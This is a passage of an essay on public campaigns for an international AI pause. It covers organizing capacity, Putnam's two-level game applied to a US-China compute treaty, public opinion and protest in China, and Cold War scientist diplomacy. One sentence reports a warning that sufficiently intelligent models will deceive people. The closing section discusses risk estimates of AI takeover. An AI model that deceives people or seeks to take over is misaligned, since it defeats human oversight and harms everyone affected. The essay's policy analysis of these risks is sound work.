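Anyone who thinks the community should not organize must believe that clumsy organizing does harm or that its members would do more good elsewhere. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks involving the public is not very dangerous, though she writes that some people see the public as a "wild and crazy god" that nobody should wake. She separately argues that mistaken regulations would very often just slow AI down. That is probably true of many rules, but a law that pushed companies to keep their most dangerous models in-house, as Leicht fears, would be an exception.

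The argument that members have better things to do than organize is convincing for a talented safety researcher. It doesn't apply to a software developer who decided he could not work in AI safety, joined PauseAI in early 2026, and quit his job to volunteer full-time. He probably wouldn't have done research if he hadn't organized.

Another response is to fund experienced organizers from outside the community. This assumes that such people want to work on extinction risk, that donors can recognize the good ones, and that the money will last. Some organizers are willing to do this work. In Pittsburgh, for example, an organizer who had worked on other causes has founded an AI safety coalition that includes two unions with about 1,000 members each.

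Donor support is less certain. If donors want proof before they give, they may favor campaigns that can count signatures over ones that develop leaders. Gates adds that groups short of money get used to thinking small and miss chances to act. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major safety funders have much of their wealth tied up in AI. A movement that slowed the industry could therefore reduce its own funding, although one person Chen consulted thought money might matter less by then.

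The remaining option is to change the community's culture. This assumes that the culture can change in time without losing the careful reasoning that makes the community's experts credible. There are signs of change. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit best known for advising people on high-impact careers, published a list of projects for millions of ordinary people. In it, Wiblin argues that the public could have more influence on AI than the companies do. Firebell, the membership group that Grace is starting, would ask members to raise the subject with friends at dinner and family at Thanksgiving, the kind of recruitment that Snow and colleagues found most effective.

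The whole community wouldn't have to change, because researchers can go on hedging while other people organize. Suppose the community found 50 good organizers and every organizer trained two more each year. There would be only 150 after one year, but 1,350 after three, more than the field's full-time workforce in 2025, so an early start matters. The starting number and training rate are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody quits, which is optimistic for unpaid work.

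## What public pressure can do across borders and in authoritarian states

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most powerful AI, so a movement could win over one government and still not stop the technology. Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind, and American voters win a two-year halt that binds only American companies. The halt would delay the most capable systems by about six months, or somewhat longer if Chinese companies had been learning from American models, and then China would lead. An advocate who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who builds it might still welcome the delay, but one who also fears what the Chinese government would do with advanced AI might not.

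Most campaigns for a pause therefore ask for a treaty. But American voters have no direct influence over Xi Jinping, and Chinese citizens can't vote him out.

### How voters at home affect a deal abroad

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with a foreign government but also needs legislators, parties or other powerful groups at home to accept the result. Putnam called the set of agreements those groups would accept a country's win-set. A treaty is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

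Suppose a treaty limits the computing power that the United States and China may use for advanced AI, and they disagree only about the American share. China will accept up to 55 percent. The numbers in the table are invented.

| What American voters do | Lowest share the Senate accepts | Possible treaties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the talks | 60% | None |
| Demand protection from catastrophe | 45% | American share of 45 to 55% |
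| Demand protection, but distrust Beijing | 52% | American share of 52 to 55% |
| Demand that America beat China | 70% | None |

Public pressure can make a treaty possible or rule it out, depending on what the public wants. It also affects who gets the better terms. If voters distrust Beijing, an American negotiator can truthfully say that the Senate would reject 50 percent, and China may have to concede more. But if that distrust grows even a little more, no deal is possible. A movement could also block a treaty by accident if its members punished any senator who voted for less than a permanent ban.

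A similar dispute followed the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. This scenario recommends a "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments slow AI down together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both governments would know where the large stocks of AI chips are, and auditors would check every data center. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that an enforced tie favors the side that is behind, which gives China a reason to agree. American hawks could refuse for the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, reports commentators' predictions that China would accept equality but not permanent American superiority, and that America would insist on staying ahead. If they are right, no deal would be acceptable in both countries. Mowshowitz agrees that such a deal will be hard to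 find, but replies that many peace treaties looked impossible until the parties signed them.

The scenario relies on voters to change what the US government will accept. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the deal follows in 2029. In China, the change has to come from the leadership.

The American win-set is especially small for formal treaties, because two thirds of the senators voting must approve them. A president can make an executive agreement without that vote, but the next president can cancel it.

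### Publics in countries without a leading laboratory

Voters in Britain, the European Union or Australia can't order OpenAI or DeepSeek to stop, but they can press their governments to convene talks, restrict access to their markets, or support a treaty.

Britain has shown that hosting a summit can influence other countries. At its 2023 AI summit, the American and Chinese governments both signed a declaration calling for international cooperation on AI's risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the summit and the first government safety institutes also prompted a group of well-connected Chinese experts to create a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. But British voters hadn't asked for the summit, and another host can choose a different focus. France's 2025 summit put much more emphasis on investment, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the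 final statement.

The EU has used access to its market to regulate foreign AI companies. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a powerful general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the accompanying code of practice in 2025, including its chapter on severe risks, while Meta refused. Experts and officials negotiated these rules without a mass movement behind them.

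Public opinion abroad helped stop an American product in 2004, when Monsanto shelved its genetically modified wheat. North American farmers could not easily keep it separate from other wheat, and Monsanto acted partly because they feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would reject their whole crop. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) explains why such pressure works on some products and not others. A company follows a foreign rule everywhere only if making a separate version for that market would be difficult or expensive. An AI company can offer separate versions, selling Europeans an older model while it trains a more dangerous one in Texas.

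The nuclear test ban shows that a smaller country can help get a treaty adopted without being able to bring it into force. When France resumed nuclear tests in the Pacific in 1995, Australians and New Zealanders protested and many boycotted French wine. President Jacques Chirac had announced eight tests but stopped after six. The next year India blocked a worldwide test ban at the negotiations in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where 158 countries voted for it. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48, even though about four in five Americans supported it in polls. China signed it but never ratified it, and the treaty has not come into force.

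A founding director of PauseAI Australia wrote, in a comment on the essay by da Rui and Fournes, that his country is not a major player in the AI race and that the same work would achieve more in the United States. He continues the work because he thinks it is still the most useful thing he can do.

### What Chinese people tell pollsters

In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans, according to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*.

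Lundgren and Tallberg found that general support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. But when people chose between specific policies, Chinese respondents' preference for safety over innovation was too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents in Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa favored international rules, while those in China and the United States did not. So the people most willing to accept international control of AI live in countries that can't stop frontier development themselves.

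There is less evidence on how the Chinese public views catastrophic risk from AI. In April 2024, researchers surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, two of China's best universities. About 61 percent thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. But the students worried more about nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics than about AI. They may become influential, but they are not typical of the Chinese public.

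The enthusiasm in these polls may also hide some fear. *China's Last Bus* traces this fear partly to the 1990s, when more than 24 million workers in state-owned companies lost their jobs while other people grew rich. Many Chinese concluded that they had to keep up with every new trend or be left behind. A woman who thinks she will lose her job unless she masters AI may tell a pollster that AI is beneficial. Most of the surveys lack the questions that would distinguish her from someone who simply likes the technology.

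People may also hide opinions that could get them into trouble. Carter, Carter and Schick tested this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), using list experiments. In this method, some people see a short list of statements and others see the same list with one sensitive statement added. Everyone reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. The researchers can then calculate

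share who agree with the sensitive statement = average count for the long list − average count for the short list

More than 90 percent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did in the list experiments.

AI is a less dangerous subject for Chinese respondents than the Party, so their answers about it are probably more honest. Pollsters can also get varied answers on sensitive subjects. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) describes a survey of 2,506 mainland adults that one expert took as evidence of lively and diverse views, even though opinion is hard to track in an authoritarian state. But the Chinese government promotes AI as a source of national strength, and some respondents may hesitate to contradict it.

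### Complaints without a movement

Chinese officials sometimes respond to public pressure. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu sent online requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 county governments. About a third replied to a plain request. Threatening to organize other people or to complain to higher officials raised the reply rate by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points. Claiming to be a loyal Party member made no difference.

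The threat to organize works because officials fear crowds, and the government tries hard to keep crowds from forming. King, Pan and Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites for *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). Censors left up a lot of harsh criticism of officials but removed posts that might draw crowds into the street, even some that supported the government.

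A Chinese citizen could therefore probably complain online that a chatbot had harmed her child, and an official might act on it, but she could not safely start a chapter of PauseAI. In March 2015, police detained five women for 37 days for planning to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on public transport. Since 2017, foreign nonprofits have also had to find an approved Chinese sponsor and register with the police, and the law bans them from political activities.

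Large protests have occasionally broken out even in authoritarian states. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in an apartment building in Ürümqi, protesters in many Chinese cities demanded an end to the government's strict pandemic lockdowns. The government dropped most of the restrictions within two weeks, though police tracked down some of the protesters. The protests may have hastened the decision, but the virus was already spreading out of control and the lockdowns were hurting the economy. The protesters had lived under the restrictions for almost three years, and few people anywhere have suffered comparably from frontier AI.

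### Reaching a closed government through its scientists

The best historical case for elite persuasion in an authoritarian state comes from the Cold War. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied how American and Soviet scientists, who met regularly from the 1950s on, influenced Soviet arms policy. He found that the Soviet system kept most outsiders away from decisions, but once a scientist had persuaded the top leader, the leader could impose the new policy on a reluctant military. In the more open American system, scientists could get a hearing more easily but had more difficulty changing policy.

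In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. His adviser, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, helped keep the moratorium going. Velikhov also arranged for an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site in 1986. American officials had often cited the difficulty of verification as a reason not to ban tests, and the Soviet government had resisted this kind of inspection for decades. A few scientists got the government to allow it, which public protest in Moscow could not have done.

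The Reagan administration kept testing anyway, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The scientists had changed what the Soviet government would accept but not what the American government would, which is the problem described in Putnam's model. Congress did not impose an American moratorium until 1992. By then a popular movement in Kazakhstan had helped close the Soviet test site, but it could organize only because Gorbachev had loosened political controls.

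Evangelista's case also depended on a leader who wanted to hear the argument. Soviet scientists had some of the same foreign contacts under Leonid Brezhnev but usually achieved less.

China has scientists who could play Velikhov's part. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Andrew Yao, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan among the leaders of the new Chinese safety association. Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people and has called for attention to existential risks. He has helped convene meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on warnings about advanced AI, much as physicists did in the Cold War. Yi Zeng signed the 2023 pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction.

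Chinese leaders have started to use similar language. In July 2026, Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for global governance based on consensus. MIRI, which wants a treaty, has listed the most encouraging statements, so its list doesn't show how much weight such statements carry. The Carnegie Endowment judges that AI safety has become a legitimate priority in China but still ranks below economic growth. It is also unclear whether the scientists persuaded Xi or he let them speak because he already agreed.

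### The belief that "they will never stop"

Da Rui and Fournes suggest that public pressure could matter even where people can't vote on the issue. American officials say they can't pause because China won't, and Chinese officials can say the same about America. They argue that if people in many countries visibly want their governments to cooperate, each side will find it harder to claim that the other will never stop. PauseAI wants to make that support visible by building chapters and partnerships across Asia.

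PauseAI has contacts and plans in China but no organized presence there yet. An American senator can learn very little about Beijing's intentions from a march in London. Even a large Chinese majority for a pause would reassure her only if she thought Xi would respect it. PauseAI could organize much more freely in Japan, South Korea or India, but she still wouldn't know what China intends.

Chinese officials can read American polls, watch American marches and count votes in Congress. Strong public support in the United States for a treaty would give them some reason to believe that the next president would keep it too. That reassurance would be useful, given how quickly Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

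International restraint can also develop without a large public, as da Rui and Fournes concede it did with human cloning. The worldwide rule is weaker than the word "moratorium" suggests, since the UN's 2005 declaration against cloning is not binding and only 84 countries voted for it. The main restraints have been national laws and scientists' disapproval.

The same disapproval has had an effect in China. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned him, as did researchers abroad, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, though no movement had demanded it. But the government gave up almost nothing by punishing him, because gene-edited babies offered China little money and no military advantage, and it would give up far more by halting frontier AI.

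### What an agreement might be worth

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates how the risk of an AI takeover depends on political will. He puts the risk at 45 percent in a world like today's, where a few people inside each company try to make AI safe with little support. He estimates that it would be about 7 percent under a strong international agreement that allowed about ten years for safety work, and 75 percent if hardly anyone tried to make AI safe.

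These are one researcher's judgments, and they have already changed. For the agreement in *AI 2040*, which he helped to write, he put the risk at about 19 percent. Part of the difference between 45 percent and either figure may arise because governments willing to sign such an agreement would probably be more careful with AI in other ways too.

Taken at face value, the estimates give a rough value for a campaign:

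reduction in risk = increase in the chance of an agreement × (45% − risk under the agreement)

If a campaign raised the chance of an agreement from 5 to 10 percent, it would reduce the risk of takeover by 1.9 percentage points using the first estimate, or 1.3 using the second. That is a lot for one campaign to achieve, but the calculation is the same whether the campaign holds marches or briefs senators. Greenblatt recommended working mainly on scenarios with much less political will, in which companies' staff and leaders decide how careful to be.

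The chance of an agreement is hard to estimate. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that *AI 2040* gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites a range of 3 to 15 percent and objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

An agreement could also fail after it is signed. In a reply to readers that accompanies Mowshowitz's post, one of the scenario's authors put the chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken before 2040 at about 50 percent, and the chance that a secret project would build AI better than top human experts by then at only about 10 percent. The authors are thus more worried that governments will stop wanting the agreement than that someone will cheat undetected. American voters could punish a president who abandoned it, but Chinese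 citizens could not do the same to their leaders, so American negotiators would need to write terms that Beijing would still have its own reasons to keep.
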